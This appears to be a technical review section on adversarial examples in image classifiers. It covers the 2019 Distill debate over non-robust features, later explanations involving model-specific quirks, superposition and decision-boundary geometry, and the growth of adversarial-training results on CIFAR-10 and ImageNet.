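Three months after the paper appeared, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on it. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, had each rebuilt the experiment with mislabelled images from scratch and obtained the effect. None of the commenters reported a failed replication, so the disagreements were mostly about what the results mean. The original paper's six authors replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

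The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who made adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing about the target class. When PGD turns a dog into an aeroplane, it may make the picture slightly bluer, because photographs of aeroplanes often include sky. To avoid adding real clues of this kind, he trained ten further networks and changed each image to lower the sum of two losses:

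$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

The first term pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the target class. The second, averaged over the ten other networks $f_i$, pushes them to keep predicting the correct label $y$. A change that lowers both terms has to exploit something specific to $f$. Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained network and repeated the shifted-label experiment with them. He used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, which is five times the ℓ2 budget used by Ilyas and colleagues.

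| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | After training on the examples: correct labels | After training on the examples: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the attacked network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one. Networks trained on them learned to give the visible shapes the wrong labels. The same network therefore has some adversarial examples that use patterns shared with other networks and some that don't, and the choice of attack determines which kind an attacker finds.

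Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Repairing a network's accidental flaws would leave the useful but fragile patterns in place, so the problem would remain. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's results strengthen their explanation of transfer, because networks could no longer learn from the examples that had stopped transferring. This is better evidence than the comparison of five architectures because Nakkiran deliberately suppressed transfer and then observed the effect on learning.

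Their reply also argued, less convincingly, that the networks in their experiment relied more on the non-robust patterns than on the visible shapes, citing the figures of 43.7% and 16.2%. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD, this difference was slight under the ℓ2 norm and reversed under the ℓ∞ norm, where the networks scored 23.7% on correct labels and 40.4% on shifted ones. Networks can learn non-robust patterns in both cases, but how much they rely on them rather than on visible shapes depends on the attack and its budget.

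Nakkiran also built a dataset in which, he argues, no useful feature is fragile. Its images are all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1, noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and a wrong label on one image in ten. A classifier that uses overall brightness can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to change its classification of almost every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data. It became brittle by fitting the wrong labels, and Bubeck and Sellke's law depends on the same condition. The example proves that fitting wrong labels can cause brittleness, but CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, so the example does not show how much of the brittleness on photographs has this cause.

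### Leaked features and borrowed labels

Two other comments proposed different reasons why the networks in the second experiment learn anything. One is that the attack may add faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the target labels are random, the feature is uncorrelated with them before the attack. If the attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards the target class each time, the feature becomes weakly but consistently correlated with the label, and a network can learn from that.

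In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect with ten features from a robust linear classifier, which were simple enough for him to prove mathematically that they were robust. A linear classifier that used only these features and trained on the images with random target labels classified 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 63.3% for the full network of Ilyas and colleagues. Leakage therefore explains at least part of that network's result, and features from a deep robust network might explain more. When trained on the images with shifted labels, Goh's classifier scored only 6.81%, which is below chance, because the robust features in those images point to the wrong class and a small change can't reverse them. Engstrom and colleagues said they designed the shifted-label version partly to rule out leakage. That version is stronger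 evidence for their hypothesis, even though training on it gives lower accuracy.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from unaltered images with wrong labels. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes, which gave 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training set. A new network trained only on the 18,768 images that the first network had labelled wrongly, with those wrong labels, classified 49.7% of the normal test set correctly. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels recognised 91.04% of real handwritten digits.

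Wallace concluded that wrong labels from a trained network carry information about that network, and that the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is an indirect form of distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this is close to their own view. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a network trained on this mistake learns a clue that works on real frogs. Distilling a useless clue wouldn't improve accuracy on normal images. In the reply printed with Wallace's comment, they also noted that the labels on Nakkiran's examples match a trained network's outputs too, yet those examples teach nothing useful. Agreement with a trained network therefore can't be the whole explanation, and it also matters what the network responds to in the images. Still, Wallace's results show that learning from apparently mislabelled images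 is less specific to adversarial examples than it first seems.

### What counts as a feature

The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too broad. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for features that were both useful and fragile among weighted sums of pixels in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. None of the data's principal directions of variation were both, because the fragile ones predicted the label poorly. He could construct such a feature by adding up many fragile, weakly predictive ones, much as in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, but also by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture meets the definition because it predicts the label and can be reversed by an attacker, even though its predictive part is robust.

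Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point about the definition but argued that mixtures of this kind can't explain their experiment. In the shifted-label set, the attack would reverse only the useless part of the mixture. The predictive part would still match the original class, so a network would learn to associate it with the wrong label and fail on normal images. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. The experiments therefore support the hypothesis better than the definition does. They show that some fragile patterns generalise to new photographs, but they don't provide a way to identify any single pattern or separate it from the others.

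It is also unclear how much the patterns depend on the data and how much on the training method. The original experiments all trained networks to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues later found, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), that the same patterns are much less useful to networks that learn without labels.

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer objected that the hypothesis is a special case of a familiar problem. Models often rely on superficial correlations in their training data, and they fail when a change in the data, called distribution shift, breaks those correlations. An attacker's small changes are one such shift among many. As an example, they cited networks that learn to classify images from only the finest detail, which people barely notice. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small changes measured by a norm are a tiny part of what models should withstand.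 They added that many researchers had regarded sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would lose, whereas training encourages models to keep that sensitivity when it comes from a useful correlation.

The exchange left little doubt that standard attacks exploit patterns that help classify normal photographs, and that attacks can also succeed without those patterns. It didn't establish how much brittleness comes from each, because Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples without such patterns are easy to make, but not how often ordinary attacks produce them. Crawford and colleagues have since proposed a way to measure this, based on whether an adversarial example also changes the answers of separately trained copies of the network. No one in 2019 tested whether a network that used only robust features would resist attacks at the usual budgets. The closest approach was the network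 trained on rebuilt images, which lost most of its robustness when the ℓ2 budget rose from 0.25 to 0.5.

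## Experiments that point to other causes

Nakkiran's attacks exploited quirks of a single network instead of patterns that many networks share. In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks do the same. Other researchers have looked for causes in how a network is trained, how it stores information, and where it places the boundaries between classes.

### How often attacks exploit one network's quirks

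Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial example an "adversarial bug" if it works without adding or removing patterns that predict the label. They treat such examples as model-specific, meaning that they should have little effect on other networks trained in the same way. Their test has four steps:

1. Train the network to be attacked and four copies of it, with the same architecture, data and settings but different random starting weights.
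2. Attack the first network with 100 steps of PGD towards a chosen wrong label, and keep only the successful examples.
3. Run the four copies on the original and on the altered image, average their class probabilities for each, and compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages. This distance is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.
4. Divide it by the average distance between clean images with those two labels.

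In symbols, for an original image $x$ with label $y$ and an adversarial example $x'$ with target label $y'$, the score is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x),\ \tilde f(x')\right)}{\rho_{y,y'}}$$

where $\tilde f$ is the average output of the four copies and $\rho_{y,y'}$ is the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. The division is necessary because confident networks produce larger distances. If clean cats and clean dogs are typically 0.8 apart and an attack on a cat moves the average output by 0.04, the score is 0.05, so the copies hardly react. A score of 1 means that the altered cat differs from the original as much as a real dog does.

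Two checks suggest that the score separates different weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in which a new network learns from adversarial images labelled with their target class. The new network's accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images was 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted labels. When they used Nakkiran's method to make examples that didn't transfer, these figures fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. They also slightly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images, as they had done with the training images. After these changes, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their target label, while 85.7% of the non-transferring ones went back to their original label.

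The next table gives the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.1. It also includes a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization, a method for finding weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary network: accuracy under attack | Ordinary network: model-specific share | Sharpness-aware network: accuracy under attack | Sharpness-aware network: model-specific share |
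|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The exact shares depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01, the ordinary network's share at 1/255 is 23.1%. But at any cut-off, the share falls steeply as the budget grows. It also fell on photographed house numbers, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it was still 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255.

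Crawford and colleagues conclude that quirks usually take a smaller change to exploit than shared patterns, and that PGD tends to exploit shared patterns when the budget is large enough. Nakkiran's method found model-specific examples within 8/255 for almost every image, so the 0.2% figure doesn't mean that an ordinary network has few quirks at that budget. PGD normally keeps changing an image after the network's answer has changed, so it can start by exploiting a quirk and end by exploiting a shared pattern.

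Sharpness-aware training reduced the model-specific share without making the shared patterns harder to manipulate. Manipulating them took an average ℓ2 change of 0.38 in both the ordinary and the sharpness-aware network, and 1.61 in the adversarially trained one.

Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two types of adversarial example probably lie on a continuum, and that some predictive patterns may leak even into examples designed to exclude them. Their measure also assumes that separately trained copies learn similar boundaries, an assumption that may fail on tasks where performance varies a lot between training runs. The four copies also share the attacked network's architecture, so the score would count a quirk of that architecture as a pattern in the data.

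### Why robust images don't make a robust network

If networks are brittle because they use fragile patterns, training on images without those patterns should make them robust. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt images to remove these patterns, but when Crawford and colleagues replicated the experiment, training on such images gave almost no protection against perturbations of 8/255. It did help at 3/255, where the network scored 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one.

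At 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks on the network had a score below 0.1, so most of them also affected its copies. These measurements don't support the explanation that the images removed the fragile patterns but left the network with quirks of its own.

Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had learned fragile patterns from the supposedly robust images. To check this, they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 images again, this time matching the features of the network trained on the robust images. Images rebuilt using an adversarially trained network look like the class they are meant to represent. The new images mostly looked like the unrelated pictures from which the rebuilding had started, as images rebuilt using an ordinary network do. The researchers compared the images only by eye.

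Their explanation is that a dataset doesn't determine which features a network will use. A robust feature can consist of many fragile ones, and a network can learn the fragile ones without combining them in the robust way. This makes the feature hypothesis more similar to the coverage argument. Rebuilding 50,000 images changes what the network learns at those images, but ordinary training still doesn't teach it how to respond when they are changed slightly.

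### Patterns that are useful only for learning from labels

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels. They used three training methods: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which trains it to remove noise. They trained networks on images that were supposed to contain only robust or only non-robust features, then trained a linear classifier on the networks' internal outputs. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with normal images.

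On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative usefulness across the four methods, including ordinary supervised learning, was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features had a relative usefulness of 0.645 in supervised learning but only 0.141 with a diffusion model. Non-robust features that Li and colleagues extracted from networks trained without labels were also of little use to other methods.

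Adversarial examples made against a supervised ResNet-50 fooled supervised networks with quite different architectures, but they transferred poorly to a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning. The training method therefore affected transfer more than the architecture did.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one type of learning, not "real" features. They compare these shortcuts to backdoors, meaningless marks that someone adds to training images so that a network will associate them with a label. But they define "feature" more narrowly than Ilyas and colleagues, who use the word for any function of the image that correlates with the label. Li and colleagues also require that different types of learning can use it. A pattern can meet only the first definition, so their results don't refute the finding that fragile patterns help to classify new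 photographs. Engstrom and colleagues had already said that not every model will necessarily learn such patterns, even if the data contain them.

The test may also be biased against non-robust features. In the images meant to contain only these features, the visible shapes belong to one class and the labels to another. A method that never uses the labels is unlikely to learn faint non-robust features when it can learn from the shapes. The linear classifier then receives mostly information about shapes, which do not predict the labels. Its poor result shows only that the method did not pick up the non-robust features, which may still be informative.

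Li and colleagues also found that the robust images gave little protection with any type of learning. A supervised network trained on one such set was 14.35% accurate under PGD at 4/255 and 12.37% accurate under AutoAttack. A network trained on robust images with contrastive learning was 0.23% accurate under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues suggest adversarial training that combines several types of learning, but haven't tested it.

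### More features than dimensions

Brittleness may also come from how networks store what they have learned. Researchers who study the inside of networks use "feature" for a concept that a network represents, such as "has fur". They often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 400 outputs has room for only 400 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can store more features if their directions are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. This works well if only a few features are active at once.

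The cost is interference. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with length 1, the strength that the network reads for feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is the interference from all the other features. In 400 dimensions, the overlap $v_i \cdot v_j$ between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.05. Suppose 1,000 other features overlap with $j$ by this much. An attacker who changes each of them by 0.02, choosing each sign to increase the reading, adds 0.001 per feature, or 1 in total, as if feature $j$ were fully present. With random signs, the total would typically be only 0.03. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues also adds up many small contributions, but they come from pixels rather than stored features.

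Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in a small network that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was active in the training data, because such a network stores more features when each is rarely active. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, which Gorton and Lewis attribute to differences in how the features are arranged.

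No one knows how to adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network, so for image classifiers they relied on an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a few active features at a time, on ImageNet networks with different degrees of adversarial training. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks, and they take this as a sign of less superposition. But those networks' outputs could also be easier to reconstruct because they vary in fewer directions. They also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues raised it only to 128, so an attack doesn't have to activate many more features in that stage.

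*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a task designed so that the correct answer is always known. Each input contains numerical evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes.

Suppose a network represents six classes, A to F, as evenly spaced directions in a plane, 60 degrees apart. An input has evidence of 1 for A and 0 for the rest. The network's scores are 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so it correctly answers A. An attacker then raises the evidence for C to 0.6. Because C's direction is 120 degrees from A's and 60 degrees from B's, the score for A falls to 0.7 and the score for B rises to 0.8. The network answers B, even though the input still has the most evidence for A and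 none for B.

When the network had as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tested. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. Superposition is therefore enough to cause brittleness in this task, though Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary.

Their account also covers the transfer of attacks between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with seven classes and two dimensions arranged the classes differently from one training run to the next, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the inputs forced nearly the same arrangement each time, 98% did. They also report that PGD's changes to the inputs closely matched the best attack predicted from the arrangement, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 (1 means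 the same direction). This is weaker evidence, because the gradient in a linear network points in the predicted direction with or without superposition.

In an experiment on real images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. If an attack makes the network classify a truck as a car, overlaps between class directions should also raise or lower the scores of other classes, such as ship and horse. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and observed changes in these other scores was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with ten dimensions, enough for each class to have its own. Clean accuracy was 58.7% with two dimensions and 89.3% with ten, so the prediction was weakest in the network that most resembled a normal one. The correlation also measures only which other scores change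 during an attack, not how small a change to the image is enough to fool the network.

Networks without a narrow layer can behave similarly. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### A boundary close to the data manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) explains brittleness by where networks place the boundary between classes. In a simplified version of the model, all natural images lie on a horizontal sheet in the middle of a room, with pictures of cats and of guacamole alternating like the squares of a chessboard. A network could separate them with vertical walls. Shamir and colleagues argue that it instead learns a nearly horizontal boundary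 very close to the sheet, with shallow dimples that pass below the cats and above the guacamole. The network labels everything above the boundary "cat" and everything below it "guacamole", so an attacker only has to push a cat a short way straight down to change its label, even if the nearest picture of guacamole is far away across the sheet.

They suggest that training produces such a boundary in two phases. A randomly placed boundary leaves many images on the wrong side, and correcting these errors pulls it towards the sheet. Training then bends it around individual groups of images. Because confidence changes steeply across the sheet, the dimples can stay shallow, which makes the bending easier. Shamir and colleagues observed both phases when they trained small networks on data confined to a line or a plane. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during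 the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as they predicted, but it was already small before training.

The account also predicts that adversarial changes point away from the data manifold. To test this, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images. They divided the total length of each adversarial change by the length of its component along the manifold. A high ratio means the change is nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They also ran attacks that could change images only along the manifold.

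| Dataset | Ratio expected for a random change | Ratio for PGD | Distance needed along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

Almost any direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a surface with far fewer dimensions. The adversarial changes were more perpendicular than random ones only on CIFAR-10. The longer distances along the manifold add little independent evidence, because in a locally linear network they would equal the ratio for PGD, and the columns nearly match.

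The approximation of the manifold is also crude. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's reconstructions were an average ℓ2 distance of 7.88 from the original images, while an adversarial example was only about 0.3 away. Still, the changes along the approximate manifold often made visual sense. When an attack turned a handwritten 8 into a 2, for example, these changes began to open the loops of the 8. Shamir and colleagues therefore associate directions along the manifold with robust features and directions away from it with non-robust ones, and consider the two accounts complementary.

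Experiments with networks trained on concentric spheres showed that adversarial examples can lie on the manifold. The account also doesn't explain transfer, which Shamir and colleagues call the main open problem. They hope the shared shape of the image manifold will help explain it.

### Observations that separate the accounts

Each account has its own explanation for the experiment in which a network learns from adversarial images with apparently wrong labels. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the attack adds patterns that predict the target class. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it activates interfering combinations of useful internal computations. Shamir and colleagues give a geometric explanation, in which the attack moves images of cats below the first network's decision boundary and images of guacamole above it, and a new network trained on the moved images and their new labels ends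 up with nearly the same boundary.

The examples that don't transfer are a problem for this geometric reading. Like those that do, they cross the first network's boundary, but a new network trained on them does no better than guessing. So it must matter where the images cross, which the geometric reading doesn't specify. The feature hypothesis predicts that training on these examples will fail, because they lack useful patterns. Superposition is compatible with the result if the examples exploit overlaps that other networks don't have.

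Adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them, which counts against a purely geometric explanation of transfer. If the shape of the data manifold alone determined which changes fool a network, networks trained on the same photographs should be vulnerable to the same changes, with or without labels. The feature hypothesis also needs to explain how the training method selects among the patterns in the data. Superposition could account for the result if each type of learning arranges features differently, but no one has shown that this explains the poor transfer.

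Varying a network's width could test superposition against the feature hypothesis. If interference is the main cause, a network with more dimensions should become more robust on the same data, as long as it doesn't use them to store more features. If the cause is a fragile pattern in the data, adding dimensions shouldn't by itself reduce the network's reliance on that pattern. But a gain from a larger network wouldn't be enough to identify interference as the cause, because Bubeck and Sellke's law also links robustness to size. The experiment would have to change the overlap between features while keeping the number of parameters fixed.

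The accounts also suggest different remedies:

| Suspected cause | Remedy | Evidence or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile patterns shared by many networks | Adversarial training | Raised the ℓ2 change needed to manipulate them from 0.38 to 1.61 |
| Quirks of one network | Sharpness-aware training | Helped at 1/255 but not at 8/255 |
| Shortcuts tied to one type of learning | Adversarial training that combines several types | Untested proposal |
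| Superposition | More dimensions, fewer stored features or weaker weight decay | Uses capacity that could serve clean accuracy |
| A boundary close to the manifold | Adversarial training to deepen the dimples | Sharper bends, which are harder to learn |

The success of adversarial training is compatible with all of these causes, so it doesn't show which is responsible. Adversarial training makes shared patterns harder to manipulate, reduces superposition in small networks and, according to Shamir and colleagues, pushes the boundary farther from the data. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network still misclassified 38% of attacked images at 8/255. More than a third of the successful attacks on it were model-specific, so even a network with no fragile patterns left to learn could need more training against attacks specific to it.

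## What adversarial training achieves as data and compute grow

Since 2017, researchers have scaled up adversarial training with more images, larger networks and more computing time. Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy has risen from 44% to about 74%.

### The record

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by the share of test images they still classify correctly under the strongest known attack. Its organisers run AutoAttack on every entry and invite outsiders to try attacks designed for a particular defence, as they explain in *RobustBench*. The leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation each time they classify an image. As a result, the competitive entries rely on adversarial training, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026).

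The table lists the main steps on CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The networks are WideResNets, and the two numbers in each name give the number of layers and the width as a multiple of the standard width.

| Year | Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES loss | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
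| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first row shows the network of Mądry and colleagues, and the last shows the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues. The 2019 entry used a slightly smaller budget of about 7.9/255.

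In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024. One 2024 entry has an AutoAttack score of 75.28%, higher than the 73.71% in the table. It takes the network of Bartoldson and colleagues and adds MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it.

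Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report that a vision transformer reached 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. The AutoAttack result is the highest cited here for CIFAR-10 that no later attack has lowered, but it comes from the people who trained the network.

On ImageNet, where the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, the best entry in Bunzel's survey also uses MeanSparse and has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. This robust accuracy is probably a little too high as well, since adapted attacks took 2.2 points off the MeanSparse result on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points off the one RobustBench lists for CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes).

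### The loss and the averaging of weights

The first large gain after 2017 came with a new loss function. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019, and most of the later record holders use it. Where Mądry and colleagues minimise the loss on the attacked image alone, TRADES has one term for the clean image and another for the difference that the attack makes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(f_\theta(x),\,y) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

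KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network gives both images the same class probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The number β sets the weight of consistency relative to accuracy on clean images.

Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a clean photograph of a cat and 0.6 after the attack. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the divergence is about 0.23. With β = 5, the total is about 1.24, most of which comes from the change in the network's answer. The second term doesn't contain the label $y$, so the network can also learn to be consistent from unlabelled pictures.

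On the same type of network, TRADES's robust accuracy is nine points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues, and its clean accuracy is two points lower. The entries also differ in other details of training, so the loss may not explain the whole difference. A larger β should in principle raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy, but when Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 in training a transformer, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% while robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

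Weight averaging is a smaller trick in which the trainer keeps a running average of the network's weights. After each adjustment to the weights, the trainer replaces the average with 0.995 times the old average plus 0.005 times the new weights. The contribution of any one set of weights to the average therefore halves after about 140 more adjustments. The trainer then tests the network with the averaged weights, which are less sensitive to the last few batches of images.

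To find out which training settings matter, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with different sizes, losses, activation functions, numbers of attack steps and training schedules, with and without a million synthetic images. They then fitted a model that predicts a network's robust accuracy from these settings. The most informative settings were the use of synthetic images, the loss and the number of weights. The choice of loss and weight averaging made a large difference without synthetic images, but mattered less when the images were added, while size mattered more. However, the networks with weight averaging also trained for four times as long as those without, so the experiment can't separate the effect of averaging from that of longer training.

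RobustBench entries also show larger networks helping more when there is more training data. Without extra images, going from WideResNet-34-20 to WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy only from 56.82% to 57.14%. With 100 million synthetic images, a small residual network reached 58.50%, WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% and WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%.

### Images from a generator

The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. To measure their effect, Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer for the same number of passes and varied only the share of training images that were synthetic. They estimated robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, a slightly weaker test than AutoAttack.

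| Synthetic share of training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The 17-point gain is probably larger than a WideResNet would show, because transformers need a lot of data even for ordinary classification. But the last row is remarkable for any architecture, because a network trained without any real photographs was almost as robust as the one trained on the best mixture.

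It is odd that synthetic images help. The generator learned from the CIFAR-10 training set and no other real pictures, so its output can't contain more information about cats and ships than the 50,000 photographs and the generator's design provide. Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound on the extra data that robustness needs. It covers every learning method, including training a generator and then training a classifier on its output. If the 50,000 photographs had limited robust accuracy to 57%, synthetic images could not have raised it to 70%. Most of the missing robustness could be learned from the original photographs, but adversarial training on them alone had failed to learn it.

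Huang and colleagues found a second way to use diffusion models in adversarial training. While training a classifier on attacked images, they pushed its internal outputs towards those of a frozen diffusion model given a lightly noised copy of the same image. Without synthetic images, this raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 from 55.27% to 57.71% and its clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. It also added about 0.7 points to a transformer trained with 50 million synthetic images.

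Huang and colleagues checked whether the diffusion model helps only because it has seen noisy pictures. They trained an encoder of the same design to classify noisy pictures instead of generating clean ones, and used that as the guide. With this guide, the classifier's robust accuracy was 62.62%, compared with 64.09% with the diffusion model and 63.35% with no guide. Learning to generate images therefore seems to give a network something useful for robustness that learning to classify noisy ones doesn't, though it is unclear what. They suspect that the quality of the synthetic images may matter less than people have assumed, and mention earlier evidence that such images are easier to classify than real ones.

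### Robust overfitting

After a certain point, training for longer on the original 50,000 images lowers robust accuracy on test images, even though the loss on attacked training images keeps falling and clean test accuracy stays stable. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this effect, called robust overfitting, in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020).

The usual precaution is to stop early. In the 2023 recipe that reached 70.69%, the trainer sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them after every pass, and keeps the version of the network that does best on them. Wu and colleagues, who trained with 50 million synthetic images, skipped this step to keep their procedure simple and used the last version. Robust accuracy still rose from 71.31% to 72.52% when they trained the same transformer three times as long. Huang and colleagues call using synthetic images arguably the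 most effective remedy found so far.

Robust overfitting is what we would expect from a shortage of data. The network learns to keep its answers fixed around each training image, but this doesn't carry over to new images, and more varied training images improve the result. Robust overfitting is hard to explain by a network that is too small or an attack that is too strong to resist, because the network would then fail on the training images as well.

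Synthetic data may instead help by reducing the harm from wrong labels. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training sometimes change a picture so much that its label no longer fits. A network that fits every attacked training image would then be fitting some wrong labels, and in Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, this was enough to make a robust network brittle. A vast supply of synthetic images would help because a network that sees most images only a few times has less opportunity to memorise wrong labels. We can't tell from the success of synthetic data which of the two problems it solves.

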